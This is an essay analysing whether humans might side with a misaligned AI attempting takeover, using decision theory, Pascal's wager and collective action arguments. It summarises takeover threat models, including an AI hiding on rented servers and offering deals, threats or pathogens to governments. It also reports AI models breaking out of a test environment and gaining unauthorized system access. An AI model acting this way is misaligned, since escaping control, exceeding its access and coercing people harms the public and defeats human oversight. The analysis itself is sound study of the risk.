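# Siding with an AI because it is expected to win: the argument, the collective action problem and the remedies

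## The argument for joining an AI that is expected to win

In wars and revolutions, some people join the side they expect to win, whatever they think of its cause. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have described a hypothetical version of this choice, in which an AI tries to take power away from humans. Some humans help it because they think it will succeed anyway and will treat its helpers better than everyone else. Their help could make the attempt more dangerous, since an AI that can recruit people has options that an AI without human help lacks.

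The AI in this scenario is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and the public do not share. Misalignment can be minor, as when a chatbot flatters people because flattery earned it high ratings in training. This AI, however, has goals that give it a reason to take control from humans and keep it. Defection here means knowingly helping such a system against other humans in the hope of a personal reward. A loyalist is a person who could defect and does not.

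The argument for defecting has three steps:

1. The AI will probably win.
2. One person cannot change that, either by helping or by refusing.
3. If the AI wins, the people who helped it will fare better than the people who resisted.

So, the argument concludes, anyone who gets the chance to help should take it.

The argument relies on predictions, so it can persuade even someone who dislikes the AI and dreads its victory. It is not a moral argument either. Even if every step were true, it would show only that helping the AI is in the defector's interest, and people often refuse to do things that are in their interest. The argument has the form of a bet, somewhat like Pascal's wager on the existence of God, and depends on the odds and the stakes.

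The argument's least supported premise is that the AI will probably win. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could win. He supposed that around 2036 a company trains an AI able to do any intellectual task that a remote worker could do. By his estimate, the computing power used to train this system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a workforce equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and grow in number. But Karnofsky assumed that the AI systems would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he left the likelihood of that for other essays. His calculation therefore supports the claim that AI could win, but a would-be defector needs the much stronger claim that it probably will.

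### Why an AI would want human help

Karnofsky argues that an AI attempting a takeover would be in serious difficulty because people can switch off the machines it runs on. If its hostility became obvious to everyone, humans could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. Human allies could give the AI somewhere safe to run by renting servers and buying property in their own names, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to detect.

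An AI would also need people for physical work, at least until it controlled enough robots. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* (2026) describes a platform called RentAHuman, where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can directly post paid jobs such as attending meetings in person, photographing locations and delivering items. People hired for this work don't need to be loyal to the AI. A willing accomplice could provide things a hired stranger cannot, such as a password, a signature or the authority to give an order. A minister or a general who sided with an AI would also bring legitimacy, since the people below them are used to obeying whoever holds the office.

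How much an AI needs people to side with it depends on when it acts. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks and economics of advanced AI, explained this in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Suppose hostile AIs stay hidden while humans, unaware that they have lost control of their computers, keep building automated factories and armies. The takeover may then consist of little more than the machines not obeying a human order, and human accomplices would add almost nothing. Human factions matter more if an AI moves early, perhaps because it risks discovery or because a later generation of AI is about to replace it.

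An AI that is certain of victory has little reason to recruit anyone. It might still do so to win faster or more easily, but on Shulman's account, the AI with the most to gain from human help has not yet secured its position. An offer is therefore some evidence that the outcome is still open, which weakens the argument for joining.

### Offers to collaborators

Shulman mostly discussed offers to governments. He imagined a misaligned AI that has escaped human control and can copy itself elsewhere. It approaches countries that lag behind in AI or are on bad terms with the leading powers, and he named North Korea, China and Russia as candidates. It offers them the technology they need to catch up in return for server farms, workers and the means to build robots, all under the AI's control. The recipient could check some of the benefits at once but would have to rely on the AI's word for the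 rest, and Shulman granted that there would be trust issues.

The offer is persuasive because others might take it. A government that refuses has to consider that a rival may accept, or that the leading powers may stay ahead of it. As Shulman put it, "If you don't do it others may accept the deal". This is the claim that one person cannot change the outcome, applied to states. Each government can tell itself that its refusal would protect nobody.

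Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he allowed that the AI might pretend to be a human group. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments to offer. One is that AIs never chose the officials who govern them, so they shouldn't have to obey. A victorious AI could treat its helpers well while giving up very little, so its promise to do so would be at least believable. It could also back up its promises with threats. An AI with good enough access to secret information could endanger individual leaders, and one with advanced biotechnology could release a slow-acting pathogen and give the remedy only to those who surrendered.

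Shulman used the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent. Small bands of conquistadors had better weapons but too few men to win on their own. Local groups with grievances against the Aztec rulers rallied around them and made up the overwhelming majority of the force that brought down the empire. Afterwards the conquerors gradually subjugated these allies too. The example is good evidence that outsiders can get locals to do most of the fighting. It is discouraging for anyone tempted by the AI's offer, because the allies picked the winner correctly and still ended up under the conquerors' rule. We cannot infer from one sixteenth-century case what an AI would do, but the case does show that people can correctly predict who will win without knowing how the winner will behave.

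Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and "genuine promises" among the ways AIs could recruit individuals as allies. In a genuine promise, the AIs tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and that "we'll treat you better when we do". That promise contains both parts of the argument, the forecast of victory and the reward.

The fullest statement of the reasoning from the helper's side comes from a commenter in an online forum discussion of whether an AI would do better to side with humanity or with more powerful future AIs. To explain how AIs might think, the commenter imagined being a human ruled by an alien species that was building AI and was about as good at coordinating as humanity is now. "I would likely side with the AI systems", the commenter wrote, expecting "a decent shot of the AI systems giving me something in return". The commenter thought the aliens would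 probably fail to repay a loyal human even if some of them sincerely wanted to.

The aliens in the story stand for humans, and the commenter was not urging anyone to betray humanity. But the story adds a consideration to the plain argument, which is how reliably each side would reward its helpers. Perhaps an AI would be better than a human government at remembering who helped it and rewarding them. If so, a promise of reward from the human side would count for less, and people loyal to humanity would have reason to ask what their own side has ever done to deserve trust. The example also makes defection look more justified than it would be in the real choice, because the person in it already lives under oppressors and has no family or fellow citizens on the aliens' side.

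### Other reasons for the same act

People might help a misaligned AI without wanting a reward. Some might do so because they have come to see it as a friend or partner. The nearest thing to a precedent is the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle in 2021 after exchanging messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika. According to Help Net Security, the sentencing judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement had influenced Chail, who was vulnerable, but noted that he had intended to kill before the conversations began. Chail was not helping an AI take power, but his case suggests that a program can influence people without rewarding them.

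Others might see an AI's victory as a reward in itself because they think AI ought to succeed humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Gizmodo reported that an earlier paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit described a similar scenario, in which "AI sympathizers" who regard advanced machines as a stage of evolution help a system break free of human control.

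A third group would not know what they were doing. Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp whose work Help Net Security summarises, describes an AI agent that splits a terrorist attack into harmless-looking errands. One contractor buys fertilizer, another rents storage, and a third scouts the venue. Each errand is legal, and no contractor knows enough to be guilty of the whole attack. Krook examined twenty combinations of actor and scenario under English criminal law and found that one produces direct liability, ten produce it only if the person had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, and nine produce none. Defection also requires knowledge, so the contractors in Krook's example are tools rather than defectors. A person who helps because the AI has threatened to kill them is a victim, even if the AI gains just as much from their help.

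These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A reward-seeker has less reason to help if the AI looks less likely to win or its promises look less reliable. News that the AI may lose would do little to discourage a believer in succession and might even spur one on. Deceived contractors need information, and people under threat need protection. Real people will also have mixed motives. Someone who has grown fond of an AI may find its promises easier to believe, and someone who mainly wants the reward has an incentive to justify helping by appealing to evolution.

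### The objection that joining an AI need not be betrayal

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett rejects the argument's assumption that there are two sides. He thinks unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share many human social and moral concepts. He would be happy to bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, much as people give some control to their children without insisting that the children have exactly the same values. In other comments he complains that "aligned" is ambiguous. Some people use it to mean that an AI shares the exact goals of a person or group, and others to mean only that it behaves decently, which an AI might do simply because the law would punish it otherwise.

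Discussion of this view has considered future wars that might set some AIs against others, with humans on both sides. In such a war, "AIs are just additional agents in the world". An AI that serves North Korea is misaligned from Washington's point of view and aligned from Pyongyang's. Siding with it would be like taking any side in a war, which people do for good or bad reasons, and calling it "betrayal" would wrongly assume that humanity is united.

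Barnett also drew the opposite lesson from the alien example. He asked why AIs that can make believable promises to people who help them seize power could not also make believable bargains with everyone under ordinary law. They could sell their labour, build up wealth and gain influence without a takeover, while humans lived on the proceeds. This is a problem for the would-be defector, because the more trustworthy the AI is, the less reason there is to think it has to seize power, and the less there is to gain from joining it early.

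The reply in the same discussion was that, early on, nobody could easily tell an AI that wants a moderate share of power from one that wants all of it. Both would make attractive promises, and both might keep the small ones for as long as human institutions could punish them. That record would be weak evidence of how they would behave once those institutions were gone.

I think the reply holds for defection in the narrow sense used here, and Barnett's objection holds for many related acts. Knowingly helping a system take power from humans in general, for private gain, is defection even if the system deserves some rights. Hiring an AI, trading with it or arguing for its legal rights is not defection, and an alliance with an AI in a war between states is not always defection. The objection is strongest where the sides are unclear. If the AIs defending a government are themselves misaligned,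 a person who wants to be loyal may not know which side to take.

### Whether anyone has done it, and why the numbers matter

As of October 2026, there is no publicly known case of a person knowingly helping a misaligned AI in the hope of a reward. No human accomplice has been reported in the year's best-known incidents. In July, as Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) recounts, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days with no direct human instruction, although OpenAI had chosen to run the test with reduced safeguards. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. The lack of reported helpers is weak evidence that there were none, since a helper would have good reason to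 hide. For now, the argument for defection rests on reasoning and analogy, because there is no record of how people respond to such an offer.

An AI that needs no help has no reason to reward it, and an AI that needs help might lose if people refuse. Yet a defector can believe, without contradiction, that the AI needs a great many helpers but does not need their help in particular. Groups often face this kind of situation, which economists and political scientists call a collective action problem. Every member would be better off if all contributed, but each does better by leaving it to the others. Mancur Olson, an American economist, gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A union wins higher pay for all the workers in a plant, including those who never paid their dues. One worker's dues hardly affect the result, so each has a reason to keep the money, and if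 all reason this way there is no union. Olson concluded that large groups will usually fail to serve their common interest unless someone compels the members to contribute or gives contributors a private benefit that others do not get.

Resistance to a takeover fits this description, but is harder for two reasons. A defector strengthens the other side, whereas a worker who withholds dues only fails to help. And in Olson's account the group uses private benefits to hold its members together, but here the AI can offer them to split the group. Still, Olson's conclusion applies when nothing ties people's choices together, and people can change that. The remaining questions are how much a single defection adds to the AI's chances and what a promise from a future ruler is worth. There is also the practical question of how many people would have to refuse before refusing became the sensible choice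 for each of them, and what pledge or organisation could get them to do it.

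## Setting the choice out as a wager

A person with an offer from a misaligned AI can defect or stay loyal, and afterwards either the AI or humans win, which makes four possible outcomes. The seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal reasoned about belief in God in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* explains that earlier thinkers had tried to prove that God exists, whereas Pascal argued that believing is the best bet for people who cannot know.

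### Pascal's wager

Pascal left several versions of his argument in unfinished notes. The simplest one uses no probabilities:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Gain everything | Life as it is |
| Wager against God | Misery | Life as it is |

In the table, someone who wagers for God does better if God exists and no worse if God does not. The worst result of wagering for God is also at least as good as the best result of wagering against, a stronger property that decision theorists call superdominance.

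Pascal expected an objection to this. Believers give up things such as worldly pleasures, and if there is no God they give them up for nothing. He answered with what decision theorists now call expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. He supposed that God is as likely to exist as not and that a believer stakes one life. A prize of two lives would make this a fair bet, and a prize of three would make it foolish to refuse.

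But the prize is an eternity of happiness, which Pascal treated as infinite. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of having believed in vain, the expected value of belief is p·∞ + (1 − p)·f. This is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected value of disbelief is finite, so someone who thinks God might exist doesn't need to work out how likely that is. Philosophers usually mean this infinite version when they speak of Pascal's wager. If an AI offered its helpers wealth or safety, the prize would be finite, so a would-be defector would need to know the odds.

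### Why defecting looks safe

The defector's table looks similar to Pascal's:

| | The AI wins | Humans win |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Life under the AI, with a reward | Life under humans, with a risk of punishment |
| Stay loyal | Life under the AI, without a reward | Life under humans |

Suppose a defector is sure that nobody will find out. The two cells on the right are then equally good, and defecting is better if the AI wins and no worse if humans win. Decision theorists say that such an option dominates the alternative, so defection seems to protect against an AI victory without any risk.

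This reasoning has two flaws. First, humans might find out and punish the defector, in which case defecting is better if the AI wins and worse if it loses, so the choice depends on the odds. Second, the argument fails even if the defection stays secret, because helping the AI makes it more likely to win.

Pascal's simplest table avoids the second weakness because wagering for God is superdominant, meaning that every result of it is at least as good as every result of wagering against. No change in the odds could therefore leave the believer worse off. Defecting to the AI is dominant but not superdominant. Life under the AI, even with a reward, may be far worse than ordinary life under humans, so a change in the odds can do great harm.

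### The running example

Suppose 1,000 people can each help an AI by defecting to its side. The AI has a 0.30 chance of winning if nobody defects, and each defector adds 0.0005, so the chance reaches 0.80 if everyone does. Each person values a human victory at 100 and an AI victory at 0. A defector also gains 10 if the AI wins and loses 10 if humans win. This reward and punishment are victory-dependent payoffs, which means each takes effect only if a particular side wins. These numbers are illustrative, and 0.30 is not a forecast.

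| | The AI wins | Humans win |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 10 | 90 |
| Stay loyal | 0 | 100 |

Let r be the reward, F the punishment and H the value of a human victory, here 100. Let P be the AI's chance of winning after this person has defected, and d the rise in that chance that the defection causes. The gain from defecting, G, then follows in three steps:

1. A person who defects can expect P·r + (1 − P)·(H − F).
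2. If the same person stays loyal, the AI's chance is only P − d, so the person can expect (1 − P + d)·H.
3. Subtracting the value of loyalty from the value of defection gives G = P·r − (1 − P)·F − d·H.

The first term is the expected reward and the second is the expected punishment. The last term, d·H, is what defectors lose by making their own side less likely to win. If G is positive, defecting has a higher expected value than staying loyal.

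| | AI's chance after defecting (P) | Expected reward | Expected punishment | Cost of helping the AI | Gain (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defector | 0.3005 | 3.005 | 6.995 | 0.05 | −4.04 |
| 500th defector | 0.55 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Last defector | 0.80 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 5.95 |

The first defector loses 4.04 and the last gains 5.95 by the same act, although the AI makes both of them the same offer. With these payoffs, G is zero when P is 0.5025. Risking a punishment of 10 for a reward of 10 is equivalent to Pascal's bet of one life to win two, which is fair at even odds. The defector needs slightly better than even odds to make up for the 0.05.

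Each person can expect 70 if nobody defects but only 26 if everyone does. Even so, the last defector had reason to join the others, since staying loyal while the other 999 defected would have been worth only 20.05.

### When the choice changes the odds

The term d·H corrects the mistake in the free-insurance argument. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates that mistake with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. He has forgotten that studying makes him more likely to pass.

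The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point about nuclear weapons. In the chapter's version of his example, a country is deciding whether to arm and knows that its rival will copy its choice. War is worth −100 if both have nuclear weapons and −50 if neither does. Peace is worth 0 with the weapons and 50 without them, partly because weapons can cause accidents. Disarming is therefore better whether there is war or peace. But a believer in deterrence might put the chance of war at 0.1 if both countries arm and 0.8 if both disarm. Arming then has an expected value of −10 and disarming has one of −30, so the country should arm.

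Jeffrey concluded that reasoning from dominance needs the extra premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed" (quoted in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5*, 2011). His own theory drops this premise and calculates the value of each act using the probabilities that hold if the person performs it. The formula for G does the same, using P for a defector and P − d for a loyalist.

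The objection shows that the free-insurance argument is invalid, but it may not change a defector's mind, because the correction is only 0.05 in the running example. If humans never punished anyone, the first defector would still gain 2.955. The correction would make defecting a loss for someone whose help alone raised the AI's chance by, for example, four percentage points. It also matters a great deal when many people reason the same way. If all 1,000 defected and humans punished none of them, each could expect 28, instead of the 70 they could expect if nobody defected.

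### "It will win anyway"

Some would-be defectors might say that the odds do not depend on them because the AI will win anyway. Cicero, the Roman statesman and philosopher, discussed a similar argument in *On Fate*, in a passage that *The Lazy Argument* gives in Latin and English. According to this argument, you are destined either to recover from an illness or not to, whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Greeks called this the idle argument. As *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) explains, anyone who accepted it might stop trying to do anything at all.

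The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* describes several replies. Aristotle thought it obvious that deliberating makes a difference. On the usual reading, he concluded that a prediction such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is not yet true or false. Carneades, a sceptic, accepted that such predictions are already true or false but denied that this makes the outcome inevitable. If I go to the doctor and get well, it was true all along that I would get well, but the treatment still cured me.

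The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the idle argument. He thought that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that bring them about. In Cicero's account, one of his examples was the wrestler Milo. If Milo is destined to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

"The AI will win" could likewise be true because people are going to help it. The claim that it will win whatever people do is much stronger and needs separate evidence. Someone who had that evidence could ignore the idle argument. If the AI were certain to win regardless, P would be 1 and d would be 0, and a defector would collect the 10.

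A weaker claim is that one person's help makes very little difference. None of the ancient replies addresses this claim, and it is true in the running example. But it means that d is small, and a small d does not make P large. The first defector's help hardly changes the odds, and the AI will still probably lose.

### Which AI wins, and what it thinks of turncoats

Critics have long objected that Pascal's table has too few columns, since other gods are possible and might reward other beliefs. As Denis Diderot put it in the eighteenth century, "An Imam could reason just as well this way". William James suggested that God might not reward people who believe only for the sake of the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention the philosopher Michael Martin's possibility of a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

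The column headed "The AI wins" also combines several possibilities. A victorious AI might reward its helpers, forget them, or decide that people who betrayed one side could betray another. If it is as likely to punish a defector by 10 as to give a reward of 10, the expected reward is zero, and even the last of the 1,000 loses 2.05 by defecting.

There may also be more than one AI. If two are competing, each is equally likely to win, and the rival gives the defector nothing, then the expected reward falls to 5. Defecting is now worthwhile only if the chance of an AI victory is above 0.67, up from 0.5025. A rival that punished people for helping its enemy would raise that threshold further.

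Pascal's defenders have answers to the many-gods objection. George Schlesinger proposed that when several bets offer an infinite reward, one should choose the most probable. Jeff Jordan suggested dismissing outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. Duncan argues in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that the ambitious form of the objection fails. These replies are less useful to a defector. No AI has taken power, so there is no tradition to consult about how one treats its helpers. An AI can announce what it will do, but the defector still has to assume that it will keep its word. And because the defector's reward is finite, the objection matters even if it only lowers r.

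The table may also be missing rows. A person could wait and see how the struggle goes, or pretend to accept the offer and report it to the authorities. If those options are available, defection could beat quiet loyalty and still not be the best choice.

### Very large promises and Roko's basilisk

An AI could respond to all these doubts by raising its offer. With the other numbers unchanged, a reward above about 23.4 would make defecting the better bet even for the first defector. A reward above 90 would make the defector better off under the AI than under humans who impose the punishment, so the defector would want the AI to win rather than merely bet on it.

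Now suppose the AI promises a reward worth 1,000,000, perhaps an immensely long and happy life. The first defector would gain in expectation even if the chance of the AI keeping its promise were only one in 40,000. This problem is known as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger promises more, until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds that of keeping it.

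Most people feel that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say exactly why. One answer is that promises are easy to make, so a larger promise should be less believable. If doubling the promise halves the chance that it is true, the expected reward stays the same. Another is that equally remote possibilities count against siding with the AI. If there is a one in 40,000 chance that the AI will give a vast reward, there may be a similar chance that it will punish turncoats on the same scale. Some of Pascal's critics also think that people can enjoy only a finite amount of happiness, which would limit r.

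A further answer is that a defector makes the bet only once. One common reason for relying on expected value is that a person's average winnings tend to approach it over many similar bets. When nearly all the expected value of a single bet comes from a tiny chance of something wonderful, by far the most likely result is that the defector loses the stake and gets nothing.

Promising an infinite reward would not help the AI. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek point out that if salvation is infinitely valuable, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected value. So does any other act, such as going out for a hamburger, if there is some chance of ending up a believer afterwards. Likewise, an infinite reward would give a person no more reason to defect today than to do nothing and perhaps defect later.

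Roko's basilisk is a similar argument that relies on a threat. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. Fear of the punishment would push people to help now. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make it famous. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills people who look at it, because on Roko's reasoning learning of the idea could put a person in danger.

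The defector's wager is more plausible than Roko's basilisk. The AI in the wager already exists, can make an explicit offer and gains something from each helper during the struggle. Roko's AI does not exist when people make their choice, so they have to imagine the threat. By the time it could punish anyone, doing so would no longer affect whether they had helped. The many-gods objection is also stronger against the basilisk, since people can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who did help to create it. But the two arguments share a weakness, because the danger depends on people acting on them. The basilisk, for example, cannot punish anybody if nobody helps to build it.

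### When the wager goes through

After these objections there are still cases in which defecting pays. Rearranging the formula for G gives the condition:

P > (F + d·H) / (r + F)

The reward r must be what a defector can realistically expect from an AI victory, after allowing for broken promises, rival AIs and a dislike of turncoats. If r is still 10, the condition is that P exceeds 0.5025. If the defector could count on secrecy or an amnesty, F would be zero and P would only have to exceed 0.005. This is close to the free-insurance argument, which is why that argument is tempting to someone who does not expect to get caught.

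So the wager works for a self-interested person who has good evidence that P is above the threshold, can rely on the reward and has little influence on the outcome. Someone who knows nothing about an AI's prospects lacks this evidence and is not entitled to put its chance of winning at one half. Pascal took the odds on God to be even because reason could not settle the question, an assumption that the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't give it a one in two chance of winning. In the running example, P passes the threshold only after several hundred people have defected, each of whom stood to lose by doing so if no one else followed.

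Pascal's wager has also drawn moral objections. Terence Penelhum argued that a God who condemns honest unbelievers is unjust, and that wagering for such a God makes a person complicit. Philosophers disagree about whether this objection is fair to Pascal. The charge of complicity applies more naturally to a defector, who actively helps bring about an outcome far worse for everyone else.

### Being polite in case of an uprising

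Some chatbot users say they already make a very small bet of this kind. Future, which publishes TechRadar, surveyed 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK in December 2024. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67 percent of the Americans who used AI said they were polite to it, and 18 percent of those polite users said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. The British figures were 71 and 17 percent.

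TechRadar reported this as 12 percent of respondents, but it is 12 percent of AI users (18 percent of 67 percent). Only about half of respondents used AI, so the share of all respondents was about 6 percent, or roughly 60 people. Government Technology's *How many people are polite to AI in case of a robot uprising?* wrongly reported it as 12 percent of the polite users.

It is hard to know how seriously to take the answers, because some respondents may have been joking, and they probably had to choose between niceness and the uprising, since the shares for the two reasons add up to 100 percent in each country. *Being Polite to AI Could Be Costing Us Millions* (Popov, 2025) recounts that someone on X wondered how much users' polite phrases had cost OpenAI in electricity. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have been joking when he replied, "Tens of millions of dollars well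 spent — you never know."

Saying "please" to a chatbot does not help an AI take power, and nobody will punish a person for it, so F and d are both zero and G is just P·r. Politeness is then worthwhile if there is any chance that a future AI will reward it. A person can accept that bet and still refuse to help an AI against other people, which would put far more at risk.

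## Working out what one defection changes

Someone tempted by the AI's offer may admit that an AI victory would be terrible and still say, "My help makes no difference." This can mean that one person's help barely raises the AI's chance of winning. It can also mean that the AI needs a certain number of helpers, and one more or fewer will almost certainly not decide the outcome, or that somebody else would do the job. These claims hold in different circumstances, so anyone who relies on one has to check that it fits their case.

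### When every defection adds a little

In the running example, each defection raises the AI's chance of winning by 0.0005, whatever the others do, and everyone, including the defector, loses 0.05 as a result. If the first person to defect is sure of escaping punishment, they gain 2.955, while the other 999 people lose 49.95 between them.

Later defections do a little less harm. People who have already changed sides lose only 80 if the AI wins, falling from 90 to 10, so the last defection lowers the combined prospects of the other 999 by about 40. Together, the 1,000 defections lower each person's prospects by 50, and the rewards and punishments offset only 6 of that on average.

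Defection also harms people the AI never approached. If eight billion people had the same stake in the outcome, raising the AI's chance of winning by 0.0005 would be as bad, in expectation, as taking a human victory away from four million of them. A rise a thousand times smaller would still be equivalent to taking it away from 4,000 people.

So the excuse is false in this case, because the defector's help makes a small difference to each person but a large one in total. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) examines attackers who each inflict a small harm on a great many victims. A defector spreads a risk in the same way.

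### When a fixed number decides the matter

Suppose that there are 1,001 people and that the AI wins if at least 501 of them defect and loses otherwise. A person is pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the AI wins, only if exactly 500 of the other 1,000 defect. If each of the others defects independently with probability p, the chance of being pivotal is the number of ways to choose 500 people out of 1,000, multiplied by p⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰.

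A pivotal defector does enormous damage. The 500 loyalists lose 100 each and the 500 other defectors lose 80 each, which makes 90,000. Multiplying this by the chance of being pivotal gives the expected cost to the others:

| Chance that each of the others defects | Expected defectors among them | Chance of being pivotal | Expected cost to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 2.5% | about 2,270 |
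| 0.45 | 450 | 0.017% | about 15 |
| 0.40 | 400 | about 3 in 100 billion | about 0.000003 |

The chance of a tie falls so sharply because the total is rarely far from its expected value. With 1,000 people deciding independently, it is typically off by about 16. At p = 0.45 a tie requires a miss of 50, roughly three times the usual error, which makes it about 150 times less likely than at p = 0.50. At p = 0.40 it requires a miss of 100, which makes it about 730 million times less likely. Doubling the miss has such a large effect because the logarithm of the reduction grows roughly with the square of the distance. Ties are as unlikely at 0.55 and 0.60 as at 0.45 and 0.40, but the AI is then almost certain to win.

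The calculation assumes that the potential defector knows p exactly, which nobody would. Someone who thinks every value of p between 0.35 and 0.55 is equally likely has the same best guess as in the middle row. But this person's chance of being pivotal is about 0.5 percent, thirty times higher, because some of the possible values lie close to 0.50. The expected loss to the others rises from 15 to about 450. Someone with no idea what p is, who treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a chance of exactly 1 in 1,001 of being pivotal.

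Much of the research on this calculation concerns voting. Zach Barnett's *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which a candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public and each of about 122 million voters supports the candidate with a probability of 50.5 percent. One vote then has an expected value of 4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars, which seems to show that voting to change the result is pointless. But that tiny number depends on the 50.5 percent being exactly right. Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett of the first section) argues that if the weaker candidate has at least a 10 percent chance of winning, then under modest assumptions the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens. The benefit grows with the number of citizens, so the size of the electorate cancels out.

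*The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, a reply to his paper, accepts that he has shown the usual pessimism to be much too hasty, but argues that he moves too quickly on one key premise. His result is therefore a reasonable estimate for a close contest, not a general law. Applied to the threshold example, a chance of 1 in 1,001 gives an expected loss to the others of about 90, while the defector gets a reward of 10 only if the AI wins.

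Owen and Grofman (1984) point out in *To vote or not to vote* that if everyone decides voting is pointless, nobody votes, and a single vote is then very likely to matter. The argument for staying at home therefore undermines itself. If all 1,001 people accept the defector's excuse, however, they all defect, and each can then truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing.

### The dispute among philosophers

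Jonathan Glover distinguished several of these excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answered with the Principle of Divisibility. Where a harm comes in degrees, a person who contributes a hundredth of it has done that much harm, even if nobody could detect it.

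Glover did not extend the principle to outcomes that depend on reaching a fixed number, such as elections. According to lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), he contrasted someone who stops helping to push a car, and so makes the others push harder, with someone who doesn't vote, and so burdens nobody. The notes add the objection that leaving a shared effort to others can be unfair even when it doesn't burden them. On Glover's view, defection in the running example is like stealing beans, and the threshold example needs a different argument.

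The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the idea that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of what the group does. Suppose five people save 25 lives and four of them could have done it alone. On the equal-share view, the fifth person is responsible for saving five lives, which would justify joining the group instead of saving a different person who will otherwise die. Parfit thought we should ask what difference each act makes, and should not ignore small chances or small effects. But he also held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If 600 of the 1,001 people defect, no single refusal would have saved the others, but on this view each defector has still done wrong.

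Parfit later gave up this last claim. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Philosophers continued to debate the original version, and *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) defends a reading of it against two critics.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tried to assess individual acts without appealing to sets of acts. He imagined a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have been sold. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which causes 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering. More generally, if n people's acts together cause a harm B, each act has an expected harm of B/n.

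Kagan then pointed out that no single person tips the balance. If exactly 25 people buy chickens, every one of them made the difference, because the order would not have gone out if any of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them did. The same is true in the threshold example, where all the defectors are pivotal if exactly 501 defect and none is if 502 do, so the 501st person to defect has no special guilt.

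His argument assumes that the customer has no special information. If a reliable caller told the customer that exactly 66 other chickens would be sold that day, the purchase would do no harm and Kagan would not condemn it. The main objection to his argument is that people often do have such information. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One purchase has almost no chance of making him print more. The average effect of a purchase is therefore a bad guide to the effect of the next one, which depends mostly on how far the likely total is from the tipping point, as the table above also shows.

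Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that the chance vanishes only if the buyer knows roughly where the tipping point is and roughly how many other people will buy. Knowing that a tipping point exists and that sales follow some trend isn't enough. Shoppers don't know these things about chickens, and Hedden thinks even industry experts couldn't work them out. Voters know more because they have polls.

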